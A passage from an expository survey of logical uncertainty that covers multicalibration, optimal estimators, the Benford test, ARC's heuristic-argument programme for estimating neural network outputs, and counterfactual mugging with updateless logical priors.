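The first term is below −2ε², since the test failed by more than ε, and the second is at most ε². So each correction lowers the squared error by more than ε². The same is true when we subtract. Step 4 can only bring a forecast closer to the truth. The squared error can't fall below zero, so we make at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. That is 25 if ε is 0.1, 2,500 if ε is 0.01, and 25 million for the primes, where ε is 0.0001.

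Suppose the questions ask whether various programs print yes, and every forecast starts at 0.5. Half of the programs contain a loop, and 90% of those print yes, compared with 30% of the rest. F contains one test for programs with a loop and one for programs without, and the tolerance ε is 0.1. The forecasts for programs with a loop start too low by 0.4, which counts as 0.2 because only half the programs have one. Two corrections raise these forecasts to 0.7 and lower the squared error from 0.25 to 0.19. The procedure then stops because both groups are within the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 is quite loose, since the forecasts for both groups are still wrong by 20 percentage points.

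We compute h(x) by running x through the tests used in the corrections and adding up the results. If each test is a circuit of s logic gates, h needs about s/(4ε²) gates, plus some for the arithmetic.

A predictor must also have good resolution to pass a rich class of tests. If some test in F gives the right answer to 99% of the questions, then a predictor that passes every test in F, including the one that weights all questions equally, has an average error of at most 2% plus a small multiple of ε. The flat forecast for primes passes only if the test class is very weak or the tolerance is large.

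### Calibration within every group

Passing the tests does not guarantee calibration in the ordinary sense. Someone might assign 90% to half the questions and 10% to the other half when the correct probabilities are the reverse. If no test in F distinguishes the two halves, all the averages will still be correct.

Multicalibration rules this out by applying every test separately to the questions that received the same forecast. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in 2018 as a fairness requirement, so that a prediction of 70% would mean the same thing for every one of many overlapping groups of people. For primes, it could require that among the numbers given 3.6%, about 3.6% of those ending in 7 are prime, and likewise for those ending in 1, 3 or 9. (The definition ignores forecasts that come up too rarely to matter.)

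This makes the predictor larger. According to *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), its size grows faster than s/ε² in every known construction and is about s/ε⁴ for one common version. With ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying s rises from 10,000 to about 100 million. A compromise, calibrated multiaccuracy, requires the predictor to pass the tests in F on all questions together and to be calibrated overall, but not within each group. It takes little more computation than the regularity lemma and is enough for several of the uses that researchers first found for multicalibration.

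### Finding the predictor

The regularity lemma bounds how large a good predictor needs to be, but finding one may take far longer than running it. Each step of the correction procedure uses a test that the predictor is failing, and which test that is depends on the true answers.

Ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, which are randomly chosen questions that somebody has already answered by doing the hard computation. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration in general takes about 1/ε³, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) gives a lower bound of about 1/ε^2.5 for a compromise between the two. With ε = 0.01, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, ordinary calibration takes 10,000 examples, multicalibration takes a million, and the compromise takes at least 100,000. If each answer takes an hour of computing on one machine,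 multicalibration takes over a century longer than ordinary calibration.

Even with plenty of examples, the procedure has to search for a failing test, and the number of circuits with s gates grows exponentially with s. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that learning the predictor can be hard even if the true answers are easy to compute. Suppose g(x) is the first bit of the ciphertext when x is encrypted with a fixed secret key. A small circuit with the key built in computes g, but anyone who could use examples to predict g noticeably better than a coin flip would have broken the cipher. Many learning algorithms avoid the problem by assuming a subroutine that does the search.

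### Passing tests larger than the predictor

In general, a predictor can't be simpler than the tests it has to pass. Trevisan and colleagues show that for any size s, there is a function that no circuit of s gates can predict well but that a somewhat larger circuit computes exactly. Any predictor of size s therefore fails the test that consists of this larger circuit.

In the counterexample, the hard function depends on s. Dwork and Tankala avoid this obstacle by fixing the function first and then choosing s to suit it. Some predictor with at most s gates then passes every test with up to s^100 gates, or any other fixed power of s. They call this predictor a supersimulator and trace the underlying result to a 2021 theorem about fairness by Dwork and four colleagues.

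The idea of the proof is to correct the predictor repeatedly, and Dwork and Tankala (2026) include a version of it in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*. If the current predictor has s gates and fails a test with up to s^100 gates, the proof uses that test to correct it. The corrected predictor may have roughly s^100 gates, so the next search covers tests with up to the hundredth power of that size, and so on. Each correction still lowers the squared error by more than ε², so with ε = 0.1 there can be at most 25 corrections. After the last one, the predictor passes every test up to the hundredth power of its own size.

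So for any family of hard questions, there is some level of effort at which even a reasoner with vastly more computing power would find no large pattern in the remaining errors. But that level can be impractically high. For questions n bits long, Dwork and Tankala's bound on s in this example is n^(10^300), which is polynomial, but no computer could ever run a circuit that large. A reasoner also can't learn from the theorem which level is right for its own questions.

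### More than two answers

Many logical questions have more than two possible answers. A digit of pi, for example, has ten. A forecast for such a question is a list of probabilities, and the number of possible lists grows very quickly with the number of answers. If we round every probability to a multiple of 1%, there are 101 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no question but about 4 trillion for a decimal digit. Multicalibration has to hold for each forecast that comes up often enough.

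Hu and Vadhan (2025) prove in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* that this growth is unavoidable. The size of a multicalibrated predictor sometimes has to be exponential in the number of possible answers. The same is true for calibrated multiaccuracy, even if F contains only one extremely simple test.

They also prove an enhanced regularity lemma that keeps the size polynomial in the number of answers. Each test can use the forecast as well as the question and a proposed answer, and the lemma requires that no test can distinguish true answers from answers drawn at random from the forecast. With two possible answers, this is essentially multicalibration. With many, the requirement is weaker than multicalibration, because a test of limited size can't store a separate rule for every possible forecast. It is still strong, and seems a sensible target for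 a reasoner who would never see most of those trillions of forecasts.

### Competing with every fast program

Kosoy takes the test class to its natural limit by comparing a forecaster with every polynomial-time program. The set-up has a distribution of questions for each size k. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + a term that shrinks as k grows

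Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities and, under some technical conditions, are calibrated. Suppose an estimator P often outputs 30%, but the answer is yes for half of those questions. A program could run P and output 50% whenever P outputs 30%, which would lower the average squared error on those questions by 0.04, so P is not optimal. If no question can have both of two properties, adding the optimal estimates for each gives an optimal estimate for having either one.

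Optimal estimators also allow a version of conditioning. Suppose one optimal estimator gives the probability that x has properties L and M, and another gives the probability that it has M. Dividing the first by the second gives an optimal estimate of L among questions that have M, provided M is not too rare. If fast programs can't tell when x lacks M, this ratio can be well defined even for an x without M. Garrabrant and colleagues have no such result for logical inductors.

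Kosoy proves that every problem has such an estimator if the estimator may use a short stored hint for each input size. The hint is the best short program for that size, and finding it may take an enormous amount of computation or be impossible.

Hints are unnecessary if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. For instance, it is easy to multiply two random primes, but apparently hard to find the last digit of the smaller prime from the product. A reasoner can generate many products whose factors it knows, run every sufficiently short program on them for a limited time, and then apply the program with the lowest squared error to the real question. The number of programs is polynomial in the problem size because their length grows only logarithmically with it.

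For some problems, no hint-free estimator is optimal. For example, let the only question of size k be "is the 10^k-th digit of pi a 7?" A program that always outputs yes has zero error at every k where the digit is a 7, and a program that always outputs no has zero error at every other k. An optimal estimator has to come close to both at every k, so it must determine the digit. The natural estimate of 10% is therefore not optimal, and neither is any other hint-free estimator unless there is a fast way to compute these digits.

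The difficulty disappears if a question of size k is about a random position between 10^k and 10^(k+1). Always answering no then has a squared error of about 0.1, compared with about 0.09 for always answering 10%. Always answering 10% is optimal if fast programs can't find any pattern in the digits.

### The Benford test

If there is only one question of each size, another option is to average along the sequence. Under Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is a 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Powers of 3 obey the law, and six of the first twenty begin with a 1.

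*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a rapidly growing sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 3^27, which is about 7.6 trillion. The next number is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, that is about 7.6 trillion levels high. Nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. A reasoner passes the Benford test if its probability that the nth number starts with a 1 approaches 30.1% as n grows.

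One could pass by simply programming in the number 30.1%, so the generalised test asks for the right probability in every sequence that looks random to fast programs. To check whether a sequence looks random with probability p, let any fast program pick out a subsequence. Among its first m sentences, the fraction of theorems must differ from p by less than

c × K × √(log log m) / √m

where K is the length of the program in bits and c is a constant. Coin flips with probability p would almost surely stay within these limits. Longer programs get more leeway because there are so many of them that some will find a pattern by luck.

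Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can pass the generalised test. To give a probability for sentence N, the algorithm looks for a reference class, a group of sentences that contains N and that a short program can recognise. It counts how many sentences in the group a theorem prover has already proved and how many it has disproved. It also runs other programs to check whether any of them picks out a subgroup with a clearly different frequency of proved sentences. The best choice is a simple class in which these programs find no such subgroup.

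If the programs and the theorem prover may run for T steps, the algorithm takes about T × N⁴ × log T steps, where N is the sentence's position in a list of all sentences. N grows exponentially with the sentence's length, so for a sentence of 100 bits it could be around 2^100. The algorithm is also not designed to satisfy the laws of probability, a limitation that logical induction later addressed.

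### Questions in any order

So far, the questions have come from a fixed distribution or sequence. In sequential calibration, they arrive one at a time, the forecaster learns each answer before the next question, and an opponent may choose the answers. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated even then, as long as it uses some randomness. A forecaster without randomness will fail, because the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, then make the answer no if the forecast is 50% or more and yes if it is lower. The program D used the same method when it computed a reasoner's probability for D's output and then did the opposite.

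Weak calibration avoids this problem by smoothing the boundaries between forecasts. For example, a forecast of 47% counts towards the record for 40% with weight 0.3 and towards the record for 50% with weight 0.7. A forecaster can then succeed without randomness, but Hazan and Kakade's *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) shows that doing so with high accuracy over many possible outcomes is probably intractable. A method whose total running time was polynomial in the number of outcomes and in 1/ε would yield a fast randomised algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies that are each nearly a best response to the other) in two-player games. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

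The proof turns a forecaster into a game solver:

1. The forecaster announces probabilities for every combination of the two players' moves.
2. Each player makes a best response to what the forecast implies about the other, smoothed so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the response.
3. The forecaster sees the moves, and the process repeats.

When the forecaster is calibrated, a typical forecast p matches the average of the players' actions when the forecast was about p. Both players were responding to p, so p is close to their best responses to p, and those responses form an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Any forecast that favours heads for one player makes the other player's response predictable and the forecast wrong, so only a forecast of 50% for both is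 stable. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that weak calibration can find fixed points of any continuous function in this way, whereas standard randomised procedures find only those of linear functions.

Hazan and Kakade's result depends on the forecaster not using randomness and on the error tolerance ε shrinking as the number of outcomes d grows, as Peng (2025) points out in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*. For randomised forecasters, the difficulty is mostly the number of rounds needed. Older methods needed about (1/ε)^d rounds. Peng's takes roughly d^(1/ε²), with very little computation in each, and Fishelson and Mohri (2026) reduce this to d^O(1/ε) in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*. If ε is fixed, this is polynomial in d. But Peng also proves that at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds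 are necessary. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) notes that this rules out any method that is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. For a single yes-or-no question per round, about 1/ε³ rounds are enough.

These forecasters need little computation partly because they don't use the content of the questions. Peng's forecaster picks at random from a set of simpler forecasters, each of which reports how often the various outcomes occurred over some recent period. Fishelson and Mohri's forecaster also uses only past outcomes, giving recent ones more weight. Such a forecaster would treat "is 10^100 + 1 prime?" and "is 10^100 + 2 prime?" alike, although the second number is obviously even.

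This kind of calibration does have practical value. In an example from Fishelson and Mohri, holding a picnic outdoors brings the planner $100 in dry weather but costs $900 in rain, so the planner should cancel whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. In the long run, a planner who follows calibrated forecasts will do at least about as well as the best fixed policy. But that policy may be to cancel every picnic, and to do much better, the planner needs forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones.

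### From averages to a single theorem

All these guarantees are averages over many questions, so a predictor that passes every test with ε = 0.01 can still be completely wrong about any one question, or about a whole topic that makes up less than 1% of the questions.

The guarantees also depend on where the questions come from. For a random number near 10^100 with no factors below 100, the right probability that it is prime is 3.6%. If the number came from software that generates primes for encryption keys, the right probability is close to 100%. In the licence plate example, you have to assume that your friend did not factor the number beforehand. Pseudo-calibration also requires a known distribution, and mathematicians rarely know one for the questions they work on.

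Working out how one new theorem should change belief in another statement is even harder. Suppose a well-calibrated reasoner gives both A and B a probability of 50%, and then somebody proves B. The two forecasts are compatible with any probability between 0 and 50% for "A and B", so the new probability of A could be anything from 0 to 100%. The reasoner could also forecast "A and B", but calibrating those forecasts would require a population of similar pairs. For the cone formula, this would mean finding many wrong formulas and counting how many give the right area for a flat ring. Different collections of wrong formulas would give different figures in place of Corfield's 0.1, and the definition of calibration does not determine which collection to use.

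Kosoy's ratio gives an answer when B is a property that many of the questions share, such as having no small factors. But dividing by the probability of B magnifies any error. If the estimate for "A and B" is off by 0.01 and B has a probability of 0.02, the conditional probability is off by 0.5. The guarantee is therefore weakest for surprising theorems, which the reasoner considered improbable and which should change its beliefs the most.

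## Can heuristic arguments serve as evidence?

Mathematicians can often estimate a quantity accurately before anyone can prove much about it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose making such estimates as systematic as proof. A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Their hypothetical algorithm, a heuristic estimator, takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π, and always returns a numerical estimate of Y, written G(Y | π). It starts by treating quantities as independent, and revises its estimate when an argument shows that they are connected.

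### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and the primality of x + 2 were independent, both numbers would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this probability over every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. The chance that neither is divisible by 2 is therefore 1/2, whereas independence gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the estimate should double. Similarly, neither is divisible by 3 only if x leaves a remainder of 2, which happens a third of the time, while independence gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Each small prime contributes a correction of this kind:

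| Prime | Chance that it divides neither number | Chance under independence | Correction | Corrections so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.37 |

The product over all primes converges to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 8,250 pairs. The actual number below a million is 8,169.

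The naive argument also predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1, and infinitely many in the long run with probability 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. That probability of 1 took account of chance but not of a connection nobody had noticed, so even a very confident heuristic estimate remains open to revision.

Most revisions are smaller. Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and noticing that multiples of a solution are also solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Two corrections for how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2%.

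With cubes, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but the expected number of solutions with numbers up to a million is only about three. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a particular algebraic formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability from 1 to 0.

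### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues ask that a heuristic estimator have these properties, two of which they can state only informally:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, suitably written as an argument, it never estimates X below 0, whatever other arguments it also receives.
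- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates (informal).
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change its estimates.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y (informal).

When they wrote, they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Taking the midpoint between the best proven bounds, for example, fails. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint method then gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the true total is 1, because exactly one of the four products is 1 and the others are 0. Presuming independence gives each product 1/4, which makes the total correct.

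A heuristic estimator need not improve its estimate with every argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by guessing 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has moved the estimate further from it.

### Cumulant propagation

The best candidate in the 2022 paper estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is a program that only adds and multiplies. The circuit's inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

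Addition is easy, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For multiplication, the crudest method multiplies the averages. It therefore estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0 for an input z, when the right answer is 1. Keeping track of covariances corrects this:

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The average product of three factors may contain a part that their averages and covariances don't account for, called the third-order cumulant. In general, a cumulant of order n measures how n quantities interact beyond what smaller groups of them explain. Averages are first-order cumulants, and covariances are second-order ones.

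Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit one operation at a time. It computes selected cumulants of each new value from those of earlier values and sets the rest to zero. An argument is a list of cumulants worth tracking.

This method has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the argument doesn't list the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to 0 and calculates

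average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

The sum-of-squares test would reject these values. In any genuine distribution, the missing covariance must be at least 0.62. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would discard information and could break the rule for sums.

A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average of the square 0.42. This guess comes from the most random distribution consistent with the known values. But for higher-order cumulants, such a distribution may not exist, and even if it does, Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time way to approximate the resulting guess.

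### Errors that an estimator should not foresee

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for a further requirement that would narrow the search. They start from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could have corrected any error it could predict.

The main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any computation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Each proof of a digit's value replaces only that digit's 4.5. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

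One way to formalise the principle is iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of it, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Before the first proof, for example, the estimator should expect its estimate after the proof to be 90. Bayesian updating has a similar property, and logical inductors acquire one in the limit. But an estimator could satisfy this equation with a special rule for expressions that mention its own output. The equation also helps little in designing an estimator, because even its simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

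The other formalisation, accuracy, compares estimates with true values over a known distribution of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X that is easy to compute if

average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0

This is essentially the multiaccuracy condition on forecasters, with no tolerance for error. It holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to the estimate cannot reduce the average squared error. It also suggests that we can merge several arguments by calculating an estimate from each and using linear regression to find the best weights.

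### Two barriers

Merging by regression can be intractable even for a simple-looking problem. Take n jointly normal quantities with average 0, and estimate the average of their product. For four quantities, with C₁₂ as the covariance of the first and second, the answer is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

Each way of dividing the quantities into pairs gives one term, so twenty quantities give 654,729,075 terms. An argument computes the sum of some well-organised subset of them.

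If two arguments cover s terms each and share k of them, the best weight for each is s/(s + k). We therefore add the arguments when they share no terms, since both get weight 1, and average them when they cover the same terms, since both get weight 1/2. Finding the weights requires knowing k, which Christiano and colleagues prove is #P-hard to compute.

This barrier assumes that the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, that the arguments describe their terms through nested unions and products, that the accuracy must be exact, and that the merged estimate must be a weighted sum. The 2024 paper conjectures that other ways of merging are intractable too. If approximate accuracy is enough, one can estimate the overlap by sampling. The paper's algorithm for this can still take exponential time when the arguments are nearly redundant, and the paper leaves open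 whether a better algorithm exists.

The other problem is to estimate the permanent of a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products of entries over all possible ways to choose one entry from each row with no two in the same column. Different independence assumptions give three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total.

If the entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, regression can make the merged estimate exactly accurate with respect to all three. For a 3 × 3 grid, the weights are about 0.87, 0.87 and −0.30. But if one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, the row and column estimates are both 0, so the merged estimate is slightly negative, even though the permanent of a grid without negative entries can't be negative. For a grid of nine 1s, the merged estimate is 8.7, although all three estimates give the correct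 value of 6.

Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate gives the right answer for nine 1s, and never gives a negative estimate when all entries are positive. However, this estimator does not satisfy the accuracy conditions. Christiano and colleagues have not found a natural estimator that satisfies those conditions and also behaves well in these cases, but they have not proved that none exists. They conclude that accuracy is the wrong formalisation, partly because it requires an arbitrary choice of distribution, but they have no replacement they find satisfactory.

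### Matching random sampling

Most of these researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use heuristic arguments to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. ARC later set a more concrete goal of estimating a program's average output at least as efficiently as random sampling does. Averaging the program's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives a mean squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. For example, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation.

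The matching sampling principle, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out, conjectures that arguments can do as well. For every type of program there should be an estimator, and for every program of that type an explanation about as long as the program's parameters, such that for every ε the estimator:

1. takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the program on 1/ε² inputs;
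2. has a mean squared error of at most ε² times the variance;
3. is "mechanistic", which means that it deduces its estimate from the program's structure.

To prevent the explanation from just containing the average, the program takes an additional input that selects a question, and the error is an average over randomly selected questions. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture.

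An example shows what ARC means by "mechanistic." Suppose the default estimate for the average output of a program with n-bit inputs is 0, and the estimator runs the program on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has computed only a hundred outputs and has no argument that connects them to the rest.

ARC nevertheless expects explanations to make up for this. Suppose the default estimate is that a yes-or-no program outputs yes on 50% of inputs, but it actually does so on 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the program has 100-bit inputs, the difference is too large to be chance, so ARC argues that the program's structure must account for it. For example, the output might depend only on the first ten bits. Given that explanation, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations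 of those bits.

An estimator that uses a problem's structure can also need far fewer samples than direct sampling. If an event requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities and multiply them. Observing the event directly would take about 10^18 samples.

### Random neural networks

The clearest success so far is a method for estimating a neural network's average output without running the network on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with random weights that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function to each number. Given the weights of one particular network, the algorithm estimates its average output over inputs drawn from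 a standard normal distribution.

The algorithm is a version of cumulant propagation that goes through the network layer by layer. If each layer has n units, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so the algorithm can drop many small terms. Terms in which the same unit appears repeatedly do not shrink with n, so the algorithm has to treat them more carefully. When Wu and colleagues removed this special treatment, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

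Sampling needs about n²/ε² operations for a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method needs only about n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial nonlinear functions, and an ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a trained network or one designed to be difficult.

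In experiments with 256 units per layer and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that add little to this count.

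The advantage is especially useful for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. That many samples would usually include no such event.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the method may lose accuracy as the weights stop being random. Nobody knows whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

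### Random formulas and permanents

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies a similar approach to averages of products of many random factors. One example is estimating what fraction of possible lists of outputs satisfies a random formula with three-variable clauses. The estimator multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result before it grows too large. Because the distribution of the remaining clauses is known, the estimator can keep the information most likely to affect the final answer.

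The method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random formulas and for the probability that a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities. It is still further behind sampling for permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

This does not conflict with the hardness of exact counting, because matching the accuracy of sampling is easy when solutions are rare. Suppose a fraction p of lists satisfies a formula. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², while sampling has a squared error of about ε²p, so zero is accurate enough whenever p is below ε². But conditioning on the formula requires a ratio of two such fractions, and two estimates of zero can't be used to estimate that ratio.

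ARC has since launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks. According to *ARC's research agenda*, an outside mathematician's assessment of the programme, entrants may use any method to estimate the average output of eight-layer networks with 256 units per layer, and the prizes total at least $100,000. The fourth-order version fell behind sampling at about eight layers.

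### Arguments instead of theorems

To condition on theorems, a Bayesian reasoner needs joint prior probabilities that cover every statement it might update. A heuristic estimator doesn't need a prior over all sentences, because the heuristic argument it is given specifies which quantities to compute and which connections to take into account, and the estimator treats everything else as independent. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the length of the argument and the calculations it requires.

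The tradeoff is that the estimator doesn't learn from examples. If nineteen of the twenty square-root digits turned out to be 7, its estimate for the last would still be 4.5 unless an argument explained the pattern. Logical inductors do learn from examples. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that an inductor would not become more confident about twin primes just because someone presented the argument above, though it could eventually learn to trust such arguments from their track record.

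The 2022 paper compares heuristic estimation to working out a prior from known causes, and sampling to updating on observed effects. According to the paper, realistic reasoning will probably need both. On this view, heuristic arguments could supply some of the numbers that conditioning requires. For example, an argument about how formulas for the cone go wrong might give a value to use in Bayes' rule in place of the 0.1 that Corfield assumed.

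### Selected arguments

Someone who chooses which arguments to present can mislead a heuristic estimator, much as Demski's troll misleads a Bayesian. Nine of the twenty square-root digits are above 4.5. If we give the estimator only the proofs for those nine, its estimate of the sum rises from 90 to 109.5, although the true sum is 78.

Selectively revealing the terms of an infinite sum may distort an estimate of it without limit. Let X be the sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over all positive whole numbers x, where f(x) is +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. Such a sum almost surely has a finite value, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone can therefore push the estimate as high as they like by revealing only positive terms, then as low as they like by revealing enough negative ones.

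Letting two opponents take turns does not solve the problem. Suppose f(x) is 2 for a third of the numbers and −1 for the rest. The terms still average zero, but the side arguing for a high value adds about 26% more per term than the other side subtracts, so the estimate grows without limit.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate would have to account for how someone chose the arguments, which a heuristic estimator does not do. They expect this to cause serious problems only for badly behaved quantities like these sums. They say that if ordinary quantities were also affected, the whole project would be in question.

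### Do explanations exist, and can anyone find them?

The programme depends on the idea that striking mathematical patterns have reasons behind them. To test this, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They acknowledge that this figure is rough because, without a formal estimator, they had to judge for themselves which arguments were convincing.

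Even if a short explanation always exists, finding it may be too hard. ARC therefore has a version of the matching sampling principle in which finding the explanation of a trained network takes no longer than training the network. The 2026 results don't test this version because they concern random networks and random formulas, which have no learned structure to explain.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from late 2023 to early 2025, thinks the full plan for AI safety has almost no chance of succeeding. *ARC's research agenda* summarises the objections. One is that a network learns some brute facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which no argument can derive from anything simpler. A search for explanations could use up all its resources on such facts and miss the behaviour that matters. A comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that ordinary training devotes a network's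 limited capacity to whatever improves its predictions. A search for explanations would need some other guide, since dangerous behaviour may not improve performance.

ARC's researchers acknowledge these obstacles but think they may be able to overcome them. According to Matolcsi, they usually give the ambitious version of the plan a 10–20% chance of success. For now they avoid the problem of brute facts by studying small networks on formally defined tasks.

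## Should an agent keep one fixed logical prior?

In certain situations, an agent does worse on average if it acts on the logical facts it has learned. Mainly for this reason, rather than to save computation, some decision theorists want a logical prior that is easy to compute and that the agent can keep using after it has learned a great deal more.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov adapted to the digits of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). In one version, a predictor who understands how you make decisions computes the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been odd. You learn the rules while you still consider odd and even equally likely, but you will have time to compute the digit before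 you answer.

The policy of paying when asked is then worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. But suppose you compute the digit, find that it is odd, and condition on that. The $10,000 is now out of reach and paying can only cost you $100, so you refuse. The predictor can foresee this, which means that you would have received nothing for an even digit either.

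An agent chooses updatelessly if it picks the policy with the highest expected value under its original prior and then follows that policy whatever it learns. In 2009, Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT), which is built on this idea. A policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might learn, so an updateless agent can still use new information. For example, it can compute the digit, use the answer to win a quiz, and still pay the predictor.

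If the predictor had flipped a coin, the agent would be giving weight to an outcome that could have happened, but because the predictor used a digit of pi, the agent has to keep assigning probability 1/2 to a statement it can prove false.

### Writing a successor

Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that this strange conclusion is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent that cannot yet compute the digit has to write a program to play the game for it. The program will be able to compute the digit, and the agent will keep the winnings. The agent only has to decide whether the program pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.

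Any agent willing to bet on digits at even odds will write a program that pays. If the same agent would refuse to pay after computing the digit, it has a reason to replace its decision procedure before the calculation. Demski makes this point in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), saying that "dumb" agents don't want to become "smart" agents.

Benson-Tilsen describes the conflict as a change of goals. Before computing the digit, the agent trades off money in the odd case against money in the even case. After finding that the digit is odd, it gives the even case no weight.

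### Thin priors

Benson-Tilsen's open problem is to find a prior that removes this conflict. He calls it a thin logical prior, and it has to meet four requirements:

1. It is updateless. Calculating its probabilities more precisely does not bring in new logical facts unless the agent explicitly conditions on them.
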